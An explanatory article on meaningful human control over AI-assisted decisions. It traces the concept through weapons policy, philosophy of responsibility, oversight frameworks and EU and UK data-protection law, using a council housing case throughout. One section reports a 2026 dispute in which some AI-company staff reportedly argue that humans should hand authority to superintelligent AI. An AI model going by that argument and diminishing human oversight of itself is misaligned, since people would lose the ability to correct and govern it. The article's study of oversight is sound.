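# Meaningful human control over decisions and goals shared with AI

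## What it means to control a decision made with AI

People have meaningful human control over a system when they control it enough that its results respond to human reasons and some person is responsible for them. The phrase comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. People now also use it for civilian software, such as programs that rank job applicants, drive cars or help officials write the rules they later apply. In all these settings, a person and an AI system both contribute to a decision. The question is what kind of contribution the person must make, and how much, to count as having controlled the decision or made it.

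Suppose a housing officer at a town council has one empty flat and two families who qualify for it. One family has waited six years in overcrowded rooms. The other has waited two years and has a child whose asthma gets worse in their damp home. The officer uses an AI system to rank applicants and to help draft the council's allocation policy, which sets how much waiting time, overcrowding and illness should count. The family that doesn't get the flat will want to know why.

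### Recommending, acting and setting the goal

Suppose the AI recommends and a person decides. The system ranks the family with the asthmatic child first, the officer reads both files, and no offer goes out until the officer signs it. The officer is *in the loop*, meaning a person must act before each decision takes effect.

The council might instead let the system send out offers itself while the officer supervises. The officer is then *on the loop*, watching and able to step in. If the officer is busy or distracted, offers go out unchecked, whereas they would wait for an officer in the loop. This supervision depends on the officer noticing a bad offer in time and having a working way to stop it.

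The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" presuppose that someone has already decided what a good result would be. Neither fits when the officer and the AI draft the policy together, because nobody has decided that yet. The officer asks how to weigh illness against years of waiting. The system proposes a points scale, the officer objects that it is hard on large families, and the system revises it. By the fourth draft, the policy contains a rule about "medical urgency" that the officer likes but did not write. The policy has become a shared goal, an aim that a person and an AI system pursue together and may both have shaped.

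Influence at this stage also affects more people than influence over a single case. A bad recommendation puts one family in the wrong place on the list, whereas a scale that gives illness too few points ranks every sick applicant too low until someone rewrites it. This happens even if an officer reads every file and signs every offer.

### Control, oversight and authorship

A signature is weak evidence that the signer was in control, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer with forty files and one afternoon will be tempted to approve whatever the system ranks first. Agreement does not prove bias, since a careful officer will usually agree with a ranking that is usually sound. The test is whether the officer would have caught an error, such as a ranking that relied on a medical letter three years out of date.

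In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap, where an automated system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. People ordinarily blame the maker or operator of a machine, who could know and control what it would do. Matthias argued that machines which learn from experience undermine this practice, because they may follow rules that the maker never wrote and the operator cannot predict. Neither then has enough control to deserve the blame. Suppose the council's system has learned from old allocations to rank people lower if they have moved house often, and a family fleeing violence loses the flat as a result. The developers did not write that rule, the officer could not see it, and the manager who bought the system had asked sensible questions about it.

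Human oversight is the work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and the person assigned to do it is the overseer. A council can create an overseer by changing a job description, but whether the overseer controls anything depends on much else, including time, training, access to the reasons behind a ranking, and the authority to overrule it. An officer who has ninety seconds per file and a manager who dislikes overrides is doing oversight but has very little control.

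Meaningful human control depends on the whole arrangement for making decisions, and the responsible person need not be the one who signs them. Suppose an AI system ranks applicants for housing and an officer signs the allocations. If the head of housing understands the system, chose its criteria for good reasons, checks that the rankings follow them and answers for the results, the allocations may well be under human control even when the officer simply passes them along.

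The officer on such a day still lacks authorship of the decision. A person has authorship of a decision when it is their own, so that they can give its reasons and answer for it. If the overcrowded family asked why they had lost, this officer could only point to the list. An officer can also have authorship without control. They may carefully weigh the asthma against the six years and be ready to defend the choice, while a data error has already removed from the list a third family with a stronger claim than either. The choice between the two remaining families is the officer's own, but the officer lacks control because the result does not respond to the facts that matter.

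### From weapons to housing lists

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the weapons debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on legal controls over weapons. In March 2013 a minister had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this could be entirely legal if the system correctly assessed what the laws of war require. Article 36 objected that this doctrine cast doubt on the minister's pledge, and that without more detail the policy risked being too ambiguous to mean anything. A promise of "human control" alone rules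 out almost nothing, because a human sets the parameters of every mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon.

The organisation therefore listed what control would have to include. The operator and the planners need to know what is in the target area, why the system has suggested this object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both immediately and later. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. These requirements apply to each individual attack, because control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each call for fresh and timely thought.

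These demands apply to the flat with little change. The officer would need to know both families' circumstances and why the system ranked one above the other, would have to make the offer rather than merely fail to cancel it, and would have to answer for it. Read strictly, the demand for a positive action rules out an officer who is only on the loop. Article 36 acknowledged a harder case. Some ships already carry anti-missile systems that fire automatically, and the argument that they are lawful is that the operator understands the sensors and controls where and for how long they run. A council could make a similar argument for a system that makes offers by itself, but only for one type of flat and only for a month. Such limits are a form of control, but Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight they would have to be.

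The paper also discusses the law of war's ban on attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The ministry had treated this as a problem that would be difficult for a machine to solve. Article 36 replied that it has no solution in that sense. Nobody can say where harm becomes excessive, applying the rule requires a moral judgement, and the law has force because people who could break it choose to comply. The officer who weighs a child's asthma against six years of waiting has to make the same general type of judgement, with far less at stake.

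The wording spread quickly. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war" (IBTimes UK, *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*). In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said that meaningful control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to diplomats from Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School (IHRC), defined fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

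In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase "meaningful human control". Some might mean control over a weapon system, others control over its critical functions, and others control over each attack, so UNIDIR urged speakers to say which they meant. The phrase is ambiguous in the same way in civilian uses. A council that can cancel its software contract has control over the system, but it may have no control over how the system ranks people, and its officer may have no control over who gets a particular flat.

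Outside the military, "meaningful human control" needed a more general definition, and philosophers proposed one with two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons and facts. The tracing condition requires that its results can be traced back to a person who understood it. Data protection law similarly treats a decision as solely automated when no human had a meaningful part in it.

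Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons, but put off deciding whether it would be binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block a mandate for treaty negotiations, although 163 countries had voted to move to negotiations in a General Assembly committee three weeks earlier (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

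Thirteen years after the British pledge, a government can still endorse human control without committing itself to much. The states agreed on wording in September, when the expert group adopted a report that requires "control and human judgment", but they interpreted it differently. Russia's delegate, in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its forms. Turkey's delegate, in another United Nations transcript, said that the words create no new legal standard and do not demand constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

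### The dispute of November 2026

In the same week, heads of AI companies quarrelled over whether people should keep control of decisions at all. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, described a view common among some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to people familiar with internal discussions, these employees think that humanity "will — and in many cases should" hand authority to superintelligent systems, which would be far more intelligent than people. They argue that once an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical. By the same reasoning, they think people should drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer.

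Mills connected this view with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei had told the *New York Times* that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if that leads to worse decisions. A spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

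Anthropic's rivals had already spoken against ceding control to AI, without naming the company. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, on 22 November. Earlier that month, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes Altman as adding that losing all agency and control in exchange for a cure for cancer was "a terrible sales pitch".

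Amodei responded on the day the Axios article appeared, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in *Newsweek*, reports that he said the article confused letting AI govern society with letting an AI system complete a particular task from beginning to end. He rejects AI government, but he thinks more automation of tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software is clearly desirable in many cases. He would still slow or stop some uses, such as AI building its own successors without adequate supervision. He also complained that rival executives repeat slogans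 about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes this complaint at length. Axios stood by its report.

They disagreed about authority, which "free will" describes only loosely. Their public positions on it are closer than the headlines suggest. Nobody quoted here defends AI government, and all three companies sell systems that do more and more work on their own. Amodei denied only that he held the view himself. The claim about his employees rests on unnamed sources, and The Straits Times noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

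His distinction is useful, but it quickly becomes hard to apply in the housing office. Giving one flat to one family looks like a task, but deciding how to weigh a child's illness against years of waiting is government on a small scale, and the officer does both with the same software. If the system then makes a thousand allocations on its own, its ranking is in effect the council's housing policy, even if no councillor voted for it.

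The comparison with cars has a related weakness. Statistics can show that a car drives more safely than a person because nearly everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better. To show that an AI allocates flats better than the officer, someone must first define a better allocation, and the two families may well disagree on the definition.

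## Philosophical theories of control and oversight

Both families could agree on what a better allocation would be and still ask whether anyone had controlled this one. Before that question arose for AI, philosophers had developed a detailed account of control to work out when people are responsible for their own actions. An influential theory of meaningful human control extends this account to actions people carry out through machines.

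Human actions have causes, including genes, upbringing and events in the brain. Some philosophers conclude from this that nobody is responsible for anything, while others believe that people have a special power to escape these causes. Compatibilists reject both views. They think that people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes if they control those actions in the right way.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called the kind of control that moral responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action if the process that led to it, such as weighing the options or following a habit, is the person's own and responds to reasons. A process responds to reasons if, across a wide enough range of circumstances, a person using it would recognise strong reasons and could act on them. Someone with a severe fear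 of open spaces may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still stay indoors. They lack guidance control because the fear would keep them inside however good the reasons for going out.

A mechanism becomes a person's own when they take responsibility for it. This requires them to believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame them for the effects. Brainwashed people do not own their decisions in this sense, even if they reason well from their implanted values. People who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin do own the decision, and cannot blame the coin. An officer who follows a ranking to allocate the flat is in a similar position, but may not understand how the ranking works.

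### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated an AI system as part of the mechanism through which people act. In the housing office, that mechanism would include the software, the officer and the council's procedures. Compatibilism suits this step because it does not base responsibility on a uniquely human power, which might be lost once a machine took over part of the decision.

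Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to develop responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition. For Nozick, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. As an example, they describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did so reliably, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. The software was tracking the background rather than the animal, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

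A system under meaningful human control must track both the relevant facts and the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour changes when either changes. A probabilistic system can qualify, although someone has to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose.

Suppose the council's policy gives points for any illness that bad housing makes worse, and the system ranks the family with the asthmatic child first. The officer can test the system by editing copies of the file. If the officer deletes the damp, the family drops down the list. If the officer replaces the asthma with a heart condition that damp also aggravates, the family keeps its place. And when councillors vote to give overcrowding more weight, the other family rises. A system that responds in these ways satisfies the tracking condition. Now suppose the system has instead learned that applicants with a letter on hospital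 paper usually won in the past. It still ranks the same family first, so an officer who checks only today's result will find nothing wrong. But it would rank a family lower if their child had equally bad asthma and a letter from a family doctor.

The tracing condition comes from the requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. Drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink when they knew they would drive. Responsibility for what an AI system does can similarly trace back to an earlier choice, possibly by someone other than the user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

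The head of housing could satisfy the tracing condition if she has run the system on old cases, found that it misreads medical letters, arranged for an officer to read those files, and expects to answer to families who lose. In another council, the developers know about the problem with the letters but assume that officers will catch the errors. The officer there accepts responsibility for every offer but believes that the software reads letters as well as a doctor would. The tracing condition fails in this council because no one person both understands the system and feels responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders and count it as a responsibility gap.

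Tracing helps prevent harm as well as assign blame, because it ensures that someone is able and motivated to act before anything goes wrong. It also creates duties for designers. Pilots ought to check in advance whether an aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system will let them do what they should in an emergency, so its makers ought to make that check possible. By the same reasoning, a vendor that forbids the council from testing its ranking software fails in its duty even if no one has lost a flat as a result.

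A decision can satisfy both conditions and still be bad. To win a battle, a commander may knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this weapon is under meaningful human control and that the commander is clearly guilty. Similarly, a council that deliberately ranked migrants last would be in control of its housing list.

### Which reasons, and whose

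The tracking condition refers to the "relevant" human reasons, so what it requires depends on which reasons those are. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arranged reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. Simple intentions, such as a driver's intention to steer right, are the closest. Plans, such as getting home, are further away, and laws and the values of a society are further still. Distance on this scale is relative, so a rover on Mars can respond to the nearest intentions of someone on Earth, even if each command takes fourteen minutes to arrive.

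They used the scale to analyse a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on "autopilot". The car's sensors missed a lorry crossing the road, and the driver, who was supposed to stay alert, did not intervene. The car did track his nearest reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. But obeying his commands was not enough to keep it under control, because it failed to track a more distant reason, which was to reach his destination safely. It missed the lorry and had no fallback when he ignored its warnings, such as slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane.

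The housing software may have the same defect. It sends an offer whenever the officer clicks "approve", so it tracks the officer's wish to send the offer, but it may not track the council's aim of housing people according to need. The officer may also want to clear forty files by five o'clock. These reasons lie at different distances from the offer on the scale, but someone still has to decide which should prevail. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that designers cannot avoid such normative choices.

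Veluwenkamp (2022) objected in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that this work had confused two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, usually understood as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Intentions and plans are motivating reasons, and they can be mistaken. If the officer wrongly believes that the overcrowded family has already moved out, a system that tracks the officer's thinking will repeat the mistake.

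Veluwenkamp argued that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. Drug addicts with irresistible cravings act on motivating reasons, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the facts that count against taking the drug. If meaningful human control is appealing because it is based on the theory of guidance control, its tracking condition must concern the same kind of reason.

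This can make it hard to say whose reasons a system tracks. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had hoped that identifying those people would help to show who controls the system. But on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same normative reasons. The fact that damp is harming a child is then a reason for the officer, the head of housing and the programmer alike, so it doesn't show which of them is responsible. Defenders of the theory could deny that reasons are shared in this way, or return to motivating reasons and find a new justification for the theory. Veluwenkamp prefers a third option, in which tracking only tests whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone determines who is responsible.

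This division of labour makes the theory clearer but harder to apply. A developer can look up the council's policy, but the two families dispute the facts that should decide between a claim based on asthma and one based on six years of overcrowding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already conceded that people may accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

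Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties that would bring the theory closer to engineering:

- People and AI work within an explicitly defined range of morally significant situations.
- They have suitable and compatible representations of each other and of the task.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
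- Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The officer with ninety seconds per file lacks the third property, because the council holds them responsible for every offer but doesn't give them the time or authority to change more than a few.

### Starting from the overseer

A different approach begins with the person assigned to watch the system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assumed that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and worked out what an overseer needs to do that. On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if they have an action available that would avert the risk (causal power), are able to carry it out (self-control), know when to do so (epistemic access), and want to (fitting intentions).

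*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or nobody reads their override requests. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what might go wrong and what each intervention would achieve. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Extreme tiredness can take it away, as can a job so dull that any normal person's attention would wander. Overseers with *fitting intentions* want to reduce the risks, with due regard for other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for people of colour may have knowledge, power and self-control, but their oversight is still ineffective.

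Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make an overseer morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. The theory of tracking and tracing doesn't require fitting intentions, so it can count a commander who deliberately breaks the law as in control. The two theories are about different things, since someone can control a system without anyone providing the protection that oversight is meant to provide.

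Sterz and colleagues also used the four conditions to examine Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A measure that helps meet one condition may undermine another. For example, if officers have to write a report after every override, they may study the files more carefully, or they may stop overriding. Someone who both uses and oversees a system may face a conflict, as when a recruiter has to find the best candidates quickly and also correct unfair rankings. One proposal is to show overseers the AI's output only after they have formed their own view, so that it does not anchor their judgement.

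*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends the four conditions to the design of interfaces and jobs. It accepts that designers may be unable to stop an overseer with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, shifted attention from the individual overseer to the organisation. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. The activity is deliberate only if an organisation gives people this role and trains them for it, so an employee who happens to notice a strange ranking is not doing oversight in this sense.

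Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight often needs at least three layers. In *real-time oversight*, someone corrects or stops individual outputs, as when the officer overrules a ranking before an offer goes out. *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. An analyst who studied a year of rankings might discover that frequent moves lower an applicant's place, a pattern no single file would reveal. *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer might use applicants' complaints to make the supplier retrain the model. People in different layers also share information, so an officer who cannot fix a fault can report it to somebody who can.

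They also distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In *error detection*, a person recognises bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, a person overrides the bad outputs and relies on the good ones. At its best, synergy produces complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Synergy is the hardest because it also requires limiting the harm overseers do by changing correct outputs.

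Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe, whereas Sterz and colleagues judge it by the overseer's position. These standards can lead to different conclusions. An alert, well-informed officer who oversees an almost faultless system may prevent no harm all year. Another officer may approve every output without checking it, while wrong allocations fall by half because the supplier updated the software, and a council that counts only harms could credit this officer with the improvement.

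Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by turning it into a template for describing an organisation's oversight and applying it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. Adding a second overseer can therefore weaken control unless someone makes clear who does what.

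### Control with nobody near the decision

Tracking and tracing do not require anyone to be present when a system acts. Critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. The military lawyer M. Roorda argued instead that NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks are enough, because commanders who follow them will deploy a weapon only where it will act as they intend. Roorda held that commanders who don't follow them are to blame for what the weapon does.

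Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, because people can control an outcome from a distance in space and time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough in practice. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to assess before sending out an autonomous weapon, including the likely presence of civilians, the weapon's ability to follow the law in that place, the chance that an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. Making the general legally responsible for these judgements does not give the general the knowledge to make them. People who depend on computers may also feel less responsible for the results, which undermines the other half of tracing.

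Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that people can also gain control by simplifying the system's surroundings. A car that cannot safely handle cyclists may still be under control on a road closed to cyclists. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes a similar policy from the weapons debate called "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the system to a defined set of conditions. The council could let its software allocate studio flats to single applicants with no medical claims and send everyone else to an officer.

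Distant control is plausible inside a box like this, because the head of housing can anticipate nearly every fact that should matter. The dispute between the two families falls outside the box, because nobody can list in advance every illness and hardship, or every way they might combine. A more capable AI might respond well to reasons nobody had listed, which would make the tracking condition easier to satisfy. The tracing condition would remain difficult to satisfy, because somebody would still have to understand what the system was likely to do in such cases. The argument for having an officer near the decision is therefore strongest where surprises are common and nobody further away understands the system well enough to answer for how it handles them.

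Gaube and colleagues note that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact, so people may have to build limits into the system before they deploy it.

### Whether blame is the right purpose

Much of this theory aims to prevent responsibility gaps. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argued in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are none. The family fleeing violence, for example, lose the flat because the system marks down people who move often. If the system's risks were morally acceptable and everyone took proper care, the harm may be blameless, like many accidents. Otherwise, the designers, manufacturers or regulators deserve blame indirectly, for letting a system with unacceptable risks into use. Neither case involves deserved blame that nobody can bear. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp see the real problem as a "control gap", which exists when a machine is riskier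 than morality allows.

*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) calls the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. It redefines a control gap as a discrepancy between the causal control that an agent exercises and the moral control that the agent should have or emulate, and proposes a "duty of moral control". *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) divides responsibility gaps into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Veluwenkamp had already pointed out in 2022 that someone may be responsible even though nobody can find out who, because many people built the system or its workings are opaque.

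Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, called the dismissal of responsibility gaps "deflationism". They replied that blame is only one form of responsibility, and that AI can also leave gaps in people's accountability to one another and to the public, and in their sense of a duty to prevent harm. This reply is convincing in the housing case. Tracing the blame to a careless supplier would not tell the family why they lost the flat, and people are still owed an explanation for a harm that is nobody's fault. But Hindriks and Veluwenkamp reject a narrower claim, that there are cases in which somebody ought to be blameworthy and nobody is, and the reply does not settle whether they are right.

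Wanting someone to blame can also distort efforts to establish human control. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) argue that the law cannot simply declare a person to be in control in order to hold someone accountable. They cite a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The court found only the human operator liable, although the US transport safety board named the company's poor safety culture as a key cause. Researchers use the term "moral crumple zone" for an overseer who takes the blame for failures that other people made likely.

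Abbink and colleagues distinguish two purposes of control: preventing harmful mistakes and making it fair to hold someone accountable afterwards. These may call for different arrangements. The council might prevent more wrong allocations by studying a thousand rankings for errors than by having an officer glance at each one. But it also needs someone who knows why a particular family lost if it is to give that family an honest answer. Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that people can control military AI in various ways, and that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of them. A council should likewise decide what it wants its officer to achieve before deciding where in the process to place the officer.

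### What has to be measured

Conceptual analysis can distinguish failures that look alike from outside. An officer might approve a bad ranking because nobody reads override requests or because the screen hides the medical evidence. The officer needs more power in the first case and better information in the second.

This account cannot establish how much power or information an officer needs, or how much they actually have. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because different settings need different amounts. Calvert complains that meaningful human control still lacks explicit guidelines for practice, and reports a method for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert such control. Gaube and colleagues warn that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into testable criteria, and that standard evaluation methods may not be adequate.

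Experiments can provide some of the missing evidence. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants who had one. This is directly relevant to tracing, which partly depends on whether people recognise their own responsibility. It is weaker evidence about epistemic access, because people can feel well informed and still miss an error. To measure epistemic access, the council could put test files with outdated medical letters into the officer's queue and count how many the officer catches.

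## What laws, regulators and company codes require

Under European data protection law, a court first has to establish whether a human took any meaningful part in the decision. If nobody did, the decision is solely automated, and the person it affects has additional rights. The court rarely needs to know how many outdated medical letters an officer would catch.

### Decisions with no meaningful human part

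The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Losing a council flat would very probably count. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for entering or performing a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

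Health data has stricter rules. A council in the EU could let software alone decide on the basis of a child's asthma only if the family had explicitly consented or a law allowed it for reasons of substantial public interest. Either way, the council would need safeguards for the family's rights.

A council cannot escape Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve", even though the article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. The EU's data protection authorities warn in their guidelines that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", a passage quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper from the Dutch data protection authority. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an officer routinely applies the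 system's ranking and has no real influence on the result, the decision is solely automated in law, even if the officer signs it.

It can also be unclear which step is the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this in December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA to explain the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had decided nothing, because lenders make the decisions.

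The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. SCHUFA would escape Article 22 because its score was only preparation, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

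By the same reasoning, if an outside company scores housing applicants and the housing officer draws strongly on the score, the company has made a solely automated decision. The legal duty then falls on the company, which knows how the score works. This partly solves the problem that developers understand a system but officers are held responsible for it.

The ruling does not specify how much reliance counts as "strong". The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. But a high rate of agreement with the score does not by itself show whether a reviewer considered each case carefully.

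In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A formula alone would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome might be. The housing officer produces this kind of explanation by deleting the record of damp from a copy of the family's file and seeing the family drop down the list. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

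### The drivers' cases

Dutch courts have examined what humans do in automated decision-making in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account that a team investigated suspected fraud before closing drivers' accounts. Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, reported that the court therefore found meaningful human intervention, which left the drivers without some of the additional protections that apply to fully automated decisions. In the Ola case, the court found that one decision was fully automated and ordered the company to explain the logic behind it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noted that no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

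A month later, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers whom an algorithm had dismissed (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). The order is weak legal authority because Uber did not appear in court to defend the case.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was more demanding in April 2023. It found that human involvement in several dismissals was little more than symbolic, since Uber had not shown what its reviewers were qualified to judge. It also held that trade secrets could not justify withholding information needed to explain an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber failed to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The parallel appeal against Ola went beyond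 dismissals. Drivers wanted to know about matters including a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began when the French regulator, CNIL, received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to its *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and when it blocked or permanently closed them over low customer ratings. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that this would be the second-largest fine under the GDPR. Uber called the fine disproportionate, said its policies include human reviews, and announced an appeal.

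Uber's reply and the regulator's finding could both be accurate if Uber's reviewers looked at a case only after the software had blocked the account. In 2021 the district court had treated a temporary block as too minor for Article 22. The regulator disagreed because drivers earn nothing while their accounts are blocked. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal also ruled on Uber in January 2026, but that case was about whether drivers are employees (Eurofound, *Uber ruling*, 2026).

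### The British test of involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in February 2026 it replaced Article 22, on solely automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The statute does not define finer degrees of involvement, for example by specifying which queries the software must put to a person.

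Unlike the old article, the new ones generally let organisations take significant decisions by software alone, as long as they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on sensitive data, so a British council still could not freely leave the asthma case to its software. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could change the test without a new Act, although Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

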